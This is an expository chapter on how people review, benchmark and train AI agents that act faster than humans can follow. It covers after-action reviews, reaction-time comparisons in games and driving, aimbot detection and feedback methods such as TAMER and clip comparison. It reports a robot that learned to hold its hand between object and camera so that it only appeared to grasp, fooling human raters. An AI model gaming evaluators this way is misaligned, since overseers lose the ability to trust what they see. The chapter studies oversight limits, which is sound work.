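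In step 3, reviewers commit to an expectation before they see the outcome. Otherwise, someone who sees three cancellations can easily decide that they look normal.

In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) tested the method in a controlled experiment with 65 people who had played strategy games but had never taken a class in AI. They randomly chose which participants would use the method. Everyone watched an agent lose a simplified StarCraft II game in which each side buys troops that march along two lanes and attack the other side's bases.

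The game paused twice, and each time participants predicted the agent's next purchase and then saw what it bought. Everyone had to describe the purchase, and the AAR/AI group also had to say why they thought the agent had made it and what they would change. Both groups then studied the same diagram, which showed the purchases the agent had considered, the situations it expected to follow and its estimated chances of winning. They marked anything that looked wrong.

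The two diagrams contained ten bugs in total. All had arisen naturally in the agent's learned model, but the researchers exaggerated most of them because people in early trials could hardly find them. In one bug, the agent predicted that a damaged base would regain health, which the game doesn't allow. In another, it estimated its chance of winning at over 99% if it bought one marine, the cheapest kind of soldier, but at 0.1% if it bought two.

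| Average per participant | With AAR/AI | Without AAR/AI |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten bugs found, with partial credit | 23% | 8% |
| Credit earned per report, as a share of the maximum | 18% | 12% |

Khanna and colleagues say that people using the method were "almost six times as likely" to find any particular bug, but their figure of 5.9 is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of finding a bug divided by the chance of missing it, and an odds ratio divides one group's odds by the other's. If half of one group and 14.5% of another find a bug, their odds are 1 and about 0.17. The odds ratio is then 5.9, but the first group is only about 3.4 times as likely to find the bug. The average shares in the table, 23% and 8%, differ by a factor of about three. That is still a large improvement from a few extra questions, and for each of the ten bugs, more people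 found it in the AAR/AI group than in the other group.

It is harder to tell which part of the method helped. The AAR/AI group answered more questions, had to finish one row of the diagram before starting another, and could label each problem. They also spent significantly more time on the task. People who used labels such as "bad prediction" or "battlefield counting issues" tended to find more bugs, but this may only be because skilled reviewers write better labels.

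Even with the method, people missed more than three-quarters of the bugs, so a clean sample is weaker evidence than it appears. If reviewers catch 23% of faults, 300 clean episodes rule out only fault rates above about 4.3%. If they catch 8%, that bound rises to 12.5%. The experiment's bugs were errors in an agent's predictions, so these catch rates may not apply to other material, but they are a reason not to assume that h is close to 1.

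### When the agent doesn't stop between decisions

The game was well suited to this kind of review because the agent made decisions at fixed points. Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues, who describe the same game in *Why did my AI agent lose?*, report that decisions were 30 seconds apart. Each decision had a clear before and after, and participants could study it for up to 40 minutes. An agent that acts 1,000 times a second makes 30,000 decisions in 30 seconds. Reviewers would have to divide its behavior into episodes and treat each episode as one decision, as in the oil-trade example.

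The experimenters had also chosen the two decisions because they contained bugs. In practice, reviewers would have to find such decisions themselves, and studying 300 decisions at 40 minutes each would take 200 hours. Tabatabai and colleagues therefore added an earlier stage, where the reviewer looks at charts of the whole game and picks the decisions worth studying. The charts show the health of the bases, the number of troops and the agent's predicted chances of winning.

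The paper illustrates the tool with an imaginary reviewer instead of testing it on real ones. The reviewer notices that the predicted chances of winning start swinging wildly at the 13th decision, opens the diagram for that decision and finds two purchases that differ by one marine. The agent estimates a 98.7% chance of winning with one and 0.5% with the other. A program could search for this kind of contradiction in every decision an agent makes, however fast it acts, and pass the worst cases to a person.

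*Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (Gu, Siu and colleagues, 2025) presents a review tool for people who have just worked with an agent to build a house in Minecraft. The tool replays the task from the person's viewpoint, the agent's viewpoint and overhead, and a language model answers questions about what the agent saw and did. A reviewer could then ask about a moment without first finding it in the video. However, the paper cites earlier work in which a language model's explanations of a robot's logs were clear but not consistently accurate, so reviewers should check the tool's answers against the record.

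Gu and colleagues also describe how military reviewers classify errors as failures of perception, decision or execution. With a good log, reviewers can classify an agent's errors the same way. If a trading program sells at a bad price, they can check whether it had received the latest prices, whether its rules called for a sale at those prices, and whether the order arrived in time.

### Blaming the wrong action

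Reviewers using AAR/AI have to say why something happened, and they may answer confidently but wrongly. In the experiment by Khanna and colleagues, the evidence of each bug was in the diagram in front of the reviewers. Finding a cause is much harder when the harm appears many actions later.

Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this problem with 26 people who played six rounds of a naval battle game. Once a minute for up to seven minutes, players divided five aircraft between defending their own carrier and attacking the enemy's. One AI adviser recommended how many to use for defense, and another recommended how many to use for attack. Both sometimes gave bad advice, so players had to learn when to overrule them.

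The timing of the defense had the greatest effect on the final score. Players did best when they sent defenders late and a few at a time. But after a bad game, many players who had attacked early switched to attacking late and kept the same defense. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players could not tell which decisions had caused the loss, and so corrected the wrong ones and blamed the wrong adviser.

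They inferred this blame from changes in strategy. They collected the players' explanations but did not analyze them, and some players may have held their aircraft back out of general caution, without any theory of what had gone wrong. The "best" defense was the one that scored highest in these games. The players also decided under time pressure, whereas a reviewer can go back through a log. But a log alone doesn't identify the cause, and the faster the agent acts, the more actions a reviewer has to consider. If harm appears two seconds after a mistake, an agent that acts 1,000 times a second has taken 2,000 actions in between. Knight Capital's technicians removed the software that was working, even though they had only eight servers to consider.

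Engineers who can rerun an agent in a simulator can test for the cause of a failure. Suppose the agent fails after 2,000 actions. They restart the simulation from the halfway point and replace the agent with a controller they trust. If that controller prevents the failure, it was still avoidable at that point, so they try again from a later one. Otherwise, they try an earlier one. Each run halves the range, so about 11 runs are enough to find the last action before the failure became unavoidable. Reviewers can then study the moments around that action in slow motion.

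This search needs an accurate simulator, a controller good enough to rescue the situation, and a failure with a turning point. Coscia's trading had no turning point because the fault was a pattern across thousands of orders.

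## Comparing the agent with a person of known speed

A reviewer who can't follow an agent's actions can still compare its results with a person's. If the agent beat people, the reviewer can ask whether it won by skill or by speed. If it caused harm, the reviewer can ask whether a careful person would have done better. Makers of game-playing agents have worked on the first question, and makers and regulators of self-driving cars have worked on the second. Both groups have had to decide how fast the person in the comparison should be.

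An agent that wins through better judgment may deserve trust with slower decisions too, but if it wins by clicking faster, its speed may conceal poor judgment.

### Slowing an agent to human pace

Researchers slow an agent down to see how much its performance in a game depends on speed. An action cap limits how many actions the agent can take in a given time. An added delay makes the agent's observations arrive late, so it has to act on a situation that has already changed, as people do.

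*At Human Speed* (2018) treats a constant delay as a reasonable stand-in for human reaction time, and its agent uses a predictive model to compensate for that delay. The paper also shows that delay alone isn't enough to match human speed, because an agent that acts on every second frame takes 1,800 actions a minute, while top StarCraft professionals rarely exceed 400.

Adding a delay to an already trained agent is a harsh test, because the agent learned to play with fresh information and may play much worse without it. Training the agent with the delay from the start is fairer. But the retrained agent may play quite differently, so its results can show whether skill at human pace is enough to win, but they don't explain why the original agent won.

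In April 2019 the AI company OpenAI's agent, OpenAI Five, beat the world champions of Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five, by two games to none. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe its delay. The game runs at 30 frames a second, and the agent observed and acted on every fourth frame. A surprise could occur at any point in those four frames, and the agent's response came four frames after the observation. The total delay was therefore 5 to 8 frames, with an average of

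6.5 × 33.3 ms ≈ 217 ms

OpenAI Five's reaction delay was close to a person's simple reaction time, but it was choosing among at least 8,000 possible actions, which would slow a person down. It also received all the visible information at once, whereas players have to click around the map to find it.

When OpenAI let the public play, the agent won 99.4% of 7,257 games. Human teams abandoned 3,140 of those games, but the agent won 99.0% of the rest. It could play very well with a roughly human delay, though it kept other advantages of speed.

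DeepMind built agents that learned to play a first-person game of capture the flag using only the pixels on the screen and the game's points. Jaderberg (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, reports that they won more often than strong human players. DeepMind later trained agents with a built-in delay of about a quarter of a second, and strong players still won only 21% of games against them. Reaction time therefore can't explain the whole advantage. Aim might explain some of it, since a delay doesn't make an agent's aim less steady.

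### AlphaStar and the five-second cap

The best-known dispute about skill and speed concerns AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for StarCraft II. In December 2018, an early version beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that the agent averaged about 280 actions a minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and that its reaction delay averaged 350 milliseconds. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking.

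Many players disagreed, because an average combines quiet stretches with the battles that decide games. One commenter in the forum thread *StarCraft II DeepMind demonstration Jan 24* complained that DeepMind "didn't put a proper peak-APM limit" on the agent (APM means actions per minute).

Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, used replays to compare AlphaStar's speed with MaNa's. In their second game, AlphaStar averaged 180 actions a minute against MaNa's 270, and it was also slower in its fastest five seconds, at a rate of 495 actions a minute against 615. But MaNa reached his peak early in the game by switching rapidly between groups of units without giving them orders, while AlphaStar reached its peak in combat, where most of its actions mattered.

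Korzekwa then looked at 15 games between professionals. In combat, the players' five-second peaks were usually between 200 and 350 actions a minute, and none was clearly above 450 once Korzekwa excluded repeated clicks and orders unrelated to the fighting. AlphaStar averaged more than 500 for over five seconds six times, with no wasted clicks. Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar had probably won through speed, but that this was harder to prove than many critics thought.

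*Did AlphaStar just click faster* summarizes a critique with higher figures: more than 1,000 actions a minute for five seconds, and more than 1,500 a minute for fractions of a second. DeepMind itself added a note that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than those of both players.

DeepMind consulted professional players about the limits for its next version of AlphaStar. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe this version in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019). They report that it had to move a camera to see different parts of the map. It took about 110 milliseconds to act on an observation and waited 370 milliseconds on average before looking again. It could take at most 22 different actions in any five seconds, or 264 a minute.

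A cap like this still permits bursts, because it doesn't control how the agent spreads its actions over the five seconds. Both players in this invented example obey it:

| Player | 1st second | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total | Fastest second, as a rate per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 22 | 300 |
| Bursting | 0 | 0 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 22 | 1,320 |

The game advances in steps of 45 milliseconds, so an agent that acts on every step can take all 22 actions within a second. If the cap applied to fixed blocks of five seconds, the agent could take 22 actions at the end of one block and 22 more at the start of the next, for 44 in two seconds. A window that slides forward continuously prevents this, but it still allows 22 actions in one second. To prevent that, researchers need another cap over a shorter period, such as seven actions a second.

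Researchers can also limit an agent's speed by spacing its actions evenly. In the experiments reported in *StarCraft II* (2017), agents acted once every eight frames, or about 180 times a minute. This prevents bursts, but it is stricter than human limits, since professionals often briefly exceed 500 actions a minute.

In its online games, the new AlphaStar had lower peak action rates than its human opponents. Playing as the Terrans, one of the game's three races, it peaked at 571 effective actions a minute, compared with 873 for people, although its average was slightly higher. (The game counts actions differently from DeepMind's cap, so 571 doesn't mean that the agent exceeded the cap.) AlphaStar still ranked above 99.8% of rated players. TLO, who was on the team and co-wrote the paper, found its control excellent but said it "doesn't feel superhuman".

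Vinyals and colleagues provided better evidence by training agents under different caps and rating them in games against a fixed set of other agents.

| Cap, as a share of AlphaStar's | 10% | 25% | 50% | 100% | 200% | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 1,145 | 1,419 | 1,536 | 1,540 | 1,411 | 1,392 |

Halving the cap barely weakened the agent, so its strength did not depend on using its full allowance. Removing the cap made the agent weaker, possibly because it refined its control of battles during training instead of learning varied strategies. The experiment used one map and one race, and it included no human opponents. People might well have found the uncapped agent harder to beat. Still, a reviewer learns more from testing a series of caps like this than from any comparison of averages.

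### Drones and table tennis in 2025 and 2026

Machines now also compete with people in fast physical contests. In 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology became the first autonomous drone to beat human champions in an international race, according to the European Space Agency (2025).

A human pilot won the next championship, in January 2026. DroneLife's *A2RL Drone Championship Tests Autonomous Racing Performance* (2026) reports that the team TII Racing recorded the fastest autonomous lap, at 12.032 seconds on a clear track. But *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026) describes how Minchan Kim beat the same team's drone in a best-of-nine final, after waiting for it to make a mistake. A single lap mainly tests speed, while a long final also tests consistency, so holding both gives some idea of each quality without slowing down the drone or the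 pilot.

Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026) reports that its table tennis robot, Ace, takes 20.2 milliseconds from sensing to acting, compared with about 230 for elite players. In April 2025, Ace beat three of five elite players but lost to both professionals it faced. Nature Asia (2026) reports that it won points by varying its spin, not just by hitting faster shots.

Ace has since improved. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports that between February and April 2026 Ace won matches against seven of eight professionals, including Miu Hirano, a former world number five. Five of the nine sessions were internal tests without outside umpires. In the other four, Ace won every match against two women, but only a third of its matches against one man and half against another.

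Ace's shots were about as fast as these opponents' shots and had less spin than their best, so it did not overpower them. It had a much larger advantage in reaction time, about 210 milliseconds. Hirano said Ace was hard to read because it moved into position early, stopped and then hit the ball, as the strongest human players do. In a person, arriving early is a sign of anticipation, but Ace may do it partly by reacting sooner.

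Sony AI could test this by delaying Ace's view of the ball by 210 milliseconds and retraining the robot. The comparison would still not be quite equal, because people watch the opponent's body and start to prepare before the opponent hits the ball, which a robot that tracked only the ball could not do.

### Judging replays for aiming software

Game companies know roughly how fast people are, and they need to find players who secretly use software to be faster. An aimbot, for example, automatically aims a player's weapon at an opponent.

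*Identify As A Human Does* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes what experienced reviewers look for in replays of the shooting game CS:GO. They watch the match from the player's point of view, check statistics such as accuracy, and ask whether the player's understanding of the game matches their results. Expert aim combined with a beginner's movement is suspicious. Cheaters also tend to have shorter and less varied reaction times than honest players. An overseer could look for the same mismatch in an agent. Superb timing combined with poor positioning would suggest that the agent wins by speed.

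*GAN-Aimbots* (2022) tested how well people make such judgments. Three experienced judges and three regular players of shooting games watched sixty 30-second clips and graded each as not suspicious, suspicious or definitely cheating. The table shows their verdicts on clips with no aiming software, a weak aimbot and a strong one.

| Clip | Judges: definitely cheating | Judges: at least suspicious | Players: definitely cheating | Players: at least suspicious |
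|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aiming software | 4% | 16% | 0% | 11% |
| Weak aimbot | 33% | 58% | 71% | 91% |
| Strong aimbot | 51% | 87% | 100% | 100% |

The experienced judges missed more cheating because they knew of honest players who seem inhumanly skilled, so they wanted exceptionally clear evidence. Yet two of their 45 verdicts on the 15 honest clips were "definitely cheating", while the regular players never gave that verdict on those clips. With only three people in each group, the difference between the groups may reflect individual temperament more than experience.

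The researchers also trained an automatic detector on mouse movements in the three-quarters of a second around each shot. They set its threshold so that it missed cheats as often as it accused honest players. Each kind of error occurred about 20% of the time with the weak aimbot and 13% to 15% with the strong one. When the detector combined its scores for up to ten shots, or about 7 seconds of play, it caught both aimbots easily. The detector and the people judged different clips, so their results aren't directly comparable, but the detector needed much less footage. Both did much worse with software that imitated human hand movements.

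Zhang and colleagues built a detector that follows the reviewers' three checks and tried it on real matches. It caught 73% of the players the game platform had banned for using aimbots, but it also flagged 28% of the players the platform considered honest. Some of those flags were correct. Experts who reviewed 60 of them found 27 suspicious, and officials confirmed all 12 suspected cheats in a further check. The detector and the reviewers therefore work best together. Zhang and colleagues want a person to verify every case before a ban, because a banned player can lose valuable property.

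### Would a careful driver have braked in time?

When a self-driving car crashes, investigators can ask whether a careful person would have avoided the collision. To answer consistently, they need a reference driver, which is a simple model of how such a person reacts and brakes.

The United Nations' Regulation 157 covers cars that drive themselves within a lane on roads such as motorways. These cars must not cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable, and the regulation includes a model of a competent and careful driver as guidance on what is preventable. Once another car cutting in has drifted 0.375 meters from the center of its lane, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognize the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking then builds to 0.774 g over 0.6 seconds.

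Take a car traveling at 60 kilometers an hour when another cuts in at a steady 40. The gap closes at v = 5.56 meters a second. If t is the delay before braking, T the time the brakes take to build up and a the full deceleration, the gap needed to avoid a collision is

d = vt + (vT − aT²/6) + (v − aT/2)² / (2a)

The three terms are the distances the car gains on the other during the delay, while the brakes build up, and under full braking until the speeds match. The table compares the careful driver with a machine that brakes equally hard after only 0.2 seconds.

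| Stage | Careful driver (t = 1.15 s) | Machine (t = 0.2 s) |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before braking | 6.4 m | 1.1 m |
| Brakes building up | 2.9 m | 2.9 m |
| Full braking | 0.7 m | 0.7 m |
| Gap needed | 10.0 m | 4.7 m |

If the gap is 12 meters, a careful driver avoids the collision, so a machine that crashes has done worse than that driver would. If the gap is 8 meters, the careful driver hits the other car at a relative speed of about 18 kilometers an hour, while the machine could have avoided the collision with more than 3 meters to spare.

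The robotaxi company Waymo uses a different reference driver, who is never impaired and always has their eyes on the conflict. That is a higher standard than the average driver, who sometimes looks away. This modeled driver's response time depends on how quickly events contradict what the driver expected. The driver responds more slowly to a car that drifts gradually than to one that swerves suddenly, because the early signs of a drift could be harmless.

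In 2022 Waymo's researchers reported simulations of a small set of real fatal crashes. They replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's error with either a simulated reference driver or Waymo's software. The reference driver avoided 62.5% of the crashes, and the software avoided 75%. The difference amounts to very few crashes in such a small set, and Waymo built both the software and the reference driver. The result also doesn't show whether the software did better because it reacted faster or because it used better judgment, such as slowing down before a conflict began.

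### Whether a person is the right standard

A human reference is practical because people already judge one another by what a careful person would have done, and a reviewer can apply that test without following every decision the machine made. The test also guards against hindsight, because the model driver is given only what was visible at the time.

The main objection to this comparison is that it excuses failures that a faster machine could easily avoid. In the example, it excuses every crash with a gap between 4.7 and 10 meters. Regulation 157 partly deals with this by also requiring the car to avoid any collision it can safely avoid without causing another.

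Fast reactions can also hide poor perception. Suppose the machine brakes within 0.2 seconds of detecting a car but detects it 0.9 seconds late. Its total delay is 1.1 seconds, slightly shorter than the careful driver's 1.15, so it would pass the test. A reviewer who looked only at whether it crashed would not learn that it had detected the car late.

It therefore makes sense to run the comparison twice, once at human speed and once with the same careful driving at the machine's speed.

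| Would a careful person have avoided the crash? | Would careful driving at machine speed have avoided it? | What follows if the machine crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The machine did worse than a careful person |
| No | Yes | The machine has a defect to fix, even if no person could have done better |
| No | No | Braking came too late to help, so reviewers should check whether the machine should have slowed down earlier |

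Requiring a machine to react as fast as possible can create other dangers. A driver following it at 60 kilometers an hour who takes 1.15 seconds to react travels 19 meters before starting to brake. If the machine brakes hard at every faint sign of danger, it may cause more collisions behind it than it prevents in front. Reviewers therefore need to count unnecessary braking as well as crashes.

Human reaction time is not a useful reference for some agents. Nobody can adjust the magnets around a fusion plasma 10,000 times a second, so engineers must compare a new controller with an older one or with a calculated optimum. In trading, reviewers can compare an agent's pattern of behavior, rather than its speed, with that of other traders. Coscia's program stood out because it cancelled large orders far more often than small ones, which would have been just as unusual in a trader who placed every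 order by hand.

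## Giving feedback to a fast agent while it learns

People's judgments can change how an agent behaves while it is still learning. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and adjusts its behavior to earn more of a numerical reward. A program usually calculates the reward, but for many tasks nobody can write a good formula for it. For those tasks, a person called the trainer can watch the agent and reward or penalize what it does.

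Suppose an agent that acts 15 times a second drives a simulated car into a wall, and the trainer presses a penalty key 400 milliseconds later. By then the agent has taken six more actions and may already be backing away. If the program penalizes the action in progress, the agent learns not to back away from walls.

### Sharing out a late penalty

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, concluded that trainers can label individual actions if several seconds separate them, but not if the agent takes several actions a second. Their method for faster agents is called TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). It starts with an assumption about how long trainers take to respond, written as a probability density f(x) for a delay of x seconds. If time step i began tᵢ seconds before the key press and ended tᵢ₋₁ seconds before it, the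 probability that the trainer meant that step is

cᵢ = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = tᵢ₋₁ to x = tᵢ

This probability is the step's credit, and the credits for all steps add up to 1. Knox and Stone set f(x) to zero below 0.2 seconds because they assumed nobody responds faster than that.

In one experiment, they treated every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds as equally likely, which makes f(x) equal to 1/0.4, or 2.5, throughout that range. An agent with 15 time steps a second spends 1/15 of a second on each, so a step that falls within the range gets a credit of

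c = 2.5 × 1/15 = 1/6

If the key press comes just as a step ends, the three latest steps get no credit, the six before them get one-sixth each, and anything older gets none. A penalty of −1 therefore gives each of those six steps −1/6.

Trainers often press a key more than once. *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration* (2019) describes a version of TAMER that adds up the shares from each press. The table shows the result for two penalties of −1 given 200 milliseconds apart.

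| When the agent acted, before the first press | Time steps | Share of first penalty | Share of second penalty | Total for each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 to 400 ms | 3 | −1/6 | 0 | −1/6 |
| 400 to 200 ms | 3 | −1/6 | −1/6 | −1/3 |
| 200 to 0 ms | 3 | 0 | −1/6 | −1/6 |

TAMER learns from many such labels to predict how the trainer would rate each action in each situation, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted rating. TAMER learns nothing when the trainer gives no feedback, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention.

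Most of the six actions that share a penalty aren't mistakes, but this matters less as feedback accumulates. If the agent makes the same mistake 20 times, that mistake gets a share of nearly every penalty, while the actions around it vary, so each is penalized less often. The method works badly if the agent always follows a mistake with the same sensible correction, because the two then share every penalty and the program can't distinguish them.

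Knox and Stone tested credit sharing on Mountain Car, where a simulated car must rock back and forth between two hills to build up enough speed to climb out. The agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, and 19 people trained it. On average, the agents they trained consistently did better than a standard learning program tuned for quick results, but they beat one tuned for longer training only for the first five attempts. Knox and Stone did not test TAMER on this task without credit sharing, so it is unclear how much the sharing helped. Their more striking result came from Tetris, where nine trainers taught agents to clear about 66 lines a game by the third game. But the Tetris agent acted less than once a second, so trainers could label each action directly.

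Credit sharing becomes less informative as agents get faster. With the same 0.4-second range, each penalty would be spread over 400 actions for an agent that acts 1,000 times a second, and over 4,000 for the fusion controller in Lausanne. At those speeds the trainer is rating a stretch of behavior, and the program needs many ratings to identify which decisions in it were bad.

### Fifteen minutes of bowling lessons

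The original TAMER used a simple linear model that couldn't learn from raw screen images. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, replaced it with a deep neural network and stored each piece of feedback so that the program could learn from it repeatedly. They also changed how credit works. Deep TAMER compares the trainer's rating h with its own prediction Ĥ(s, a) for each recent action a in situation s, and minimizes

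w × (Ĥ(s, a) − h)²

where the weight w is the action's credit. Each action's prediction moves toward the full rating, but actions that the trainer probably didn't mean have less influence on the network.

Nine people trained agents to play the Atari game Bowling, which ran at about 20 time steps a second. Each person practiced giving feedback for 10 minutes, then trained a new agent for 15 minutes, typically giving around 1,000 ratings. After seven minutes of training, the agents' average score was higher than the trainers' average. After 15 minutes, it was also higher than a professional game tester's, and six of the nine agents played better than their trainers.

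These trainers often waited to see how many pins fell, so their ratings came 2 to 4 seconds after the throw or spin that mattered. Warnell and colleagues allowed for this by treating all delays from about 0.2 to 4 seconds as equally likely. When they tried a humped distribution that Knox and Stone had suggested, the agents learned less well. It gives only about 1% of the credit to actions 2 to 4 seconds old, whereas the flat distribution gives them more than half. An engineer who measured only the trainers' reaction times would therefore have chosen the wrong delays for this game.

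Bowling is also an easy case for late feedback. The agent acts 20 times a second, but only a few actions affect each ball: where to stand, when to release it and when to make it spin. In a game where every action mattered, the same rating would cover 76 important decisions.

### When the trainer's standards change

Later systems supplemented the trainer's ratings with other information. *DQN-TAMER* (2018), for example, combines delayed human feedback with rewards from the task. But the added information doesn't make the ratings more consistent.

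In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) examined ratings from 50 people who had each watched agents learn Bowling, a treasure-hunting game and hide-and-seek. Each person rated the agents continuously on a scale from −1 to 1, for five minutes in Bowling and ten minutes in each of the other games. Similar behavior often received very different ratings, especially in the two longer games. Ji and Chen think that people reward any sensible exploration at first and later expect the agent to reach its goal.

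Their remedy is to compare each rating only with others from the same five seconds, when the trainer's standards have had little time to change. Each five-second window contains ten ratings, which make 45 pairs. In each pair, the behavior with the higher rating counts as better, unless the ratings differ by less than 5% of the full range, which counts as a tie. Agents that continued learning from these comparisons did better than agents that learned from the raw ratings, provided the trainer's feedback was good. Combining all the trainers' judgments worked more reliably, and in the harder games it did better than a reward formula designed by experts.

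These comparisons correct for changing standards but not for delay. The ratings are half a second apart, so a program that matches each rating with behavior half a second too late will also compare the wrong pieces of behavior.

*A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes simple "good" or "bad" ratings as quick and easy to give, but notes that the agent needs more of them because each one carries little information. This is a drawback when the agent is fast, because every additional rating also has to be matched to the right action.

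### Judging clips after the fact

Trainers can avoid the timing problem by comparing recordings. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought this approach to modern neural networks, building on earlier work with simpler tasks. A trainer sees two short clips of the agent and chooses the better one, or answers "tie" or "can't tell". The agent keeps practicing in the meantime, so the trainer doesn't have to respond before its next action.

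The program assigns a predicted reward to every time step and adds up the rewards in each clip. If the totals are R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that the trainer prefers the first clip is

P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

With totals of 3 and 1, the probability is about 88%. The program adjusts the predicted rewards until these probabilities fit the trainers' choices as closely as possible, and the agent learns to earn the predicted rewards.

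| | Simulated robots | Atari games |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 8, including running, hopping and reaching | 7, including Pong, Seaquest and Enduro |
| Clip length | 1.5 seconds (15 to 60 time steps) | 1.7 seconds (25 time steps) |
| Human comparisons per task | 700 | 5,500 |
| Result | Nearly matched agents trained on the true reward | Mixed: better than the true reward in Enduro, but never past the first level of Qbert |

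Trainers took 3 to 5 seconds per comparison, so a task needed between half an hour and five hours of their time. They judged less than 1% of the agent's behavior. In a separate test, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, even though it was unclear how to write a reward formula for a backflip.

Clip comparison still has a credit problem, because the trainer doesn't say which moment made one clip better. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that comparisons constrain the order of the clips but don't determine the reward for each step. A clip with one terrible step worth −1 has the same total reward as a clip with 25 slightly bad steps worth −0.04 each. The program can separate these cases only by seeing similar steps in many other clips. In the paper's method, trainers also record the reasons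 for their choices, which gives the program more to learn from.

### The hand that only seemed to grasp

Agents learn to produce whatever looks good in the clips. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help trainers judge depth.

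A second camera or a record of contact between the hand and the object would have exposed this trick, but slow motion would not have, because the hand looked right at any speed.

### What a clip leaves out

Christiano and colleagues chose the length of their clips by timing the trainers. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on. Beyond a certain length, the time they needed rose in proportion to the length of the clip, so the researchers tried to use the shortest clips in that range. The agent learned more from each longer clip, but less per frame. The researchers suspect that their clips of Qbert were too short for people to follow. *SP3O* (2026) notes that nobody has justified or theoretically examined the advantage of short clips over complete recordings.

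A 1.7-second clip can't show an action's slow consequences. The instructions also told trainers to judge only what happened in the clip and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. Reinforcement learning reduces this problem because it can connect an action with a later result. In Seaquest, for example, if trainers mark a clip in which the submarine runs out of air as bad, the agent can learn to surface earlier. OpenAI reports that its agents did learn to value oxygen in the game.

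However, that connection weakens with every time step. The Atari agents multiplied future rewards by 0.99 for each step of delay. At 15 steps a second, a result 10 seconds away counted for 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 22%, of its value, and a result a minute away for about 0.01%. With the same factor, a result one second away would count for only 0.004% of its value to an agent that acts 1,000 times a second, so engineers have to bring the factor closer to 1 for faster agents. No factor helps if the consequence never appears in a clip, as when a robot joint wears out after several months.

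Clips at normal speed also hide events that fall between two video frames, such as a 2-millisecond collision or a rapid series of corrections that keeps a robot upright. Torques, or turning forces, in a robot's joints are invisible at any speed. The standard versions of the robot tasks penalize large torques, but Christiano and colleagues removed the penalties for this reason. Training on such clips alone doesn't discourage a robot from straining its motors as long as it moves smoothly.

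Slowing the clips down by a factor of 125 would take too long. A pair of 1.5-second clips would last more than six minutes, and 700 comparisons would take about 73 hours instead of less than an hour. Trainers could instead watch 12 milliseconds of behavior slowed to last 1.5 seconds, but they would see even less of its consequences, and slow motion might make the agent's actions look more deliberate. It is usually more practical to measure brief contacts and forces automatically and display them beside a clip played at normal speed.

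### Taking over the controls

A trainer can also correct an agent by taking control and showing it what to do. A correction contains more information than a rating, but a late correction teaches the agent something different from a timely one. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) gives the example of a robot that veers off its path toward a tree. If the trainer takes over just before the crash, the robot learns how to avoid a tree, but may not learn how to stay on the path.

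One model assumes that a trainer takes over once the errors in a recent period add up to more than a threshold, α. Suppose a car drifts one unit further from its path at each time step, and its error is its distance from the path. An attentive trainer with an α of 5 takes over after three steps, when the errors total 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. A distracted trainer with an α of 20 takes over after six steps, when the errors total 21 and the car is twice as far from the path. The distracted trainer therefore never shows the agent how to respond to the beginning of a drift.

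In simulated tasks, Zhu and colleagues found that late corrections were less effective overall than prompt ones. Their experts were sometimes unintentionally late because they didn't react in time or waited to see whether the agent would recover. Zhu and colleagues therefore ask the expert afterwards roughly how late each correction was. Their program then compares behavior that led to a takeover with behavior that didn't, and learns which actions leading up to a takeover the agent should avoid. This method reduced crashes in simulations of driving and of a humanoid robot without making the agents perform worse.

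*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, similarly argues that the warning signs before a failure, the takeover and the recovery each teach something different. A program that treats all three as good driving would also learn the driving that got the agent into trouble.

Live correction requires the trainer to keep watching. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu et al., 2026) argues that fatigue, delay and cost limit how long people can train robots this way. Designers can at least give trainers time to act after noticing a problem. In *PAKT* (2026), the trainer holds down a button to pause the robot's learned behavior and guides the robot by hand or with a controller. But the robot may already have made the mistake by the time the trainer presses the button.

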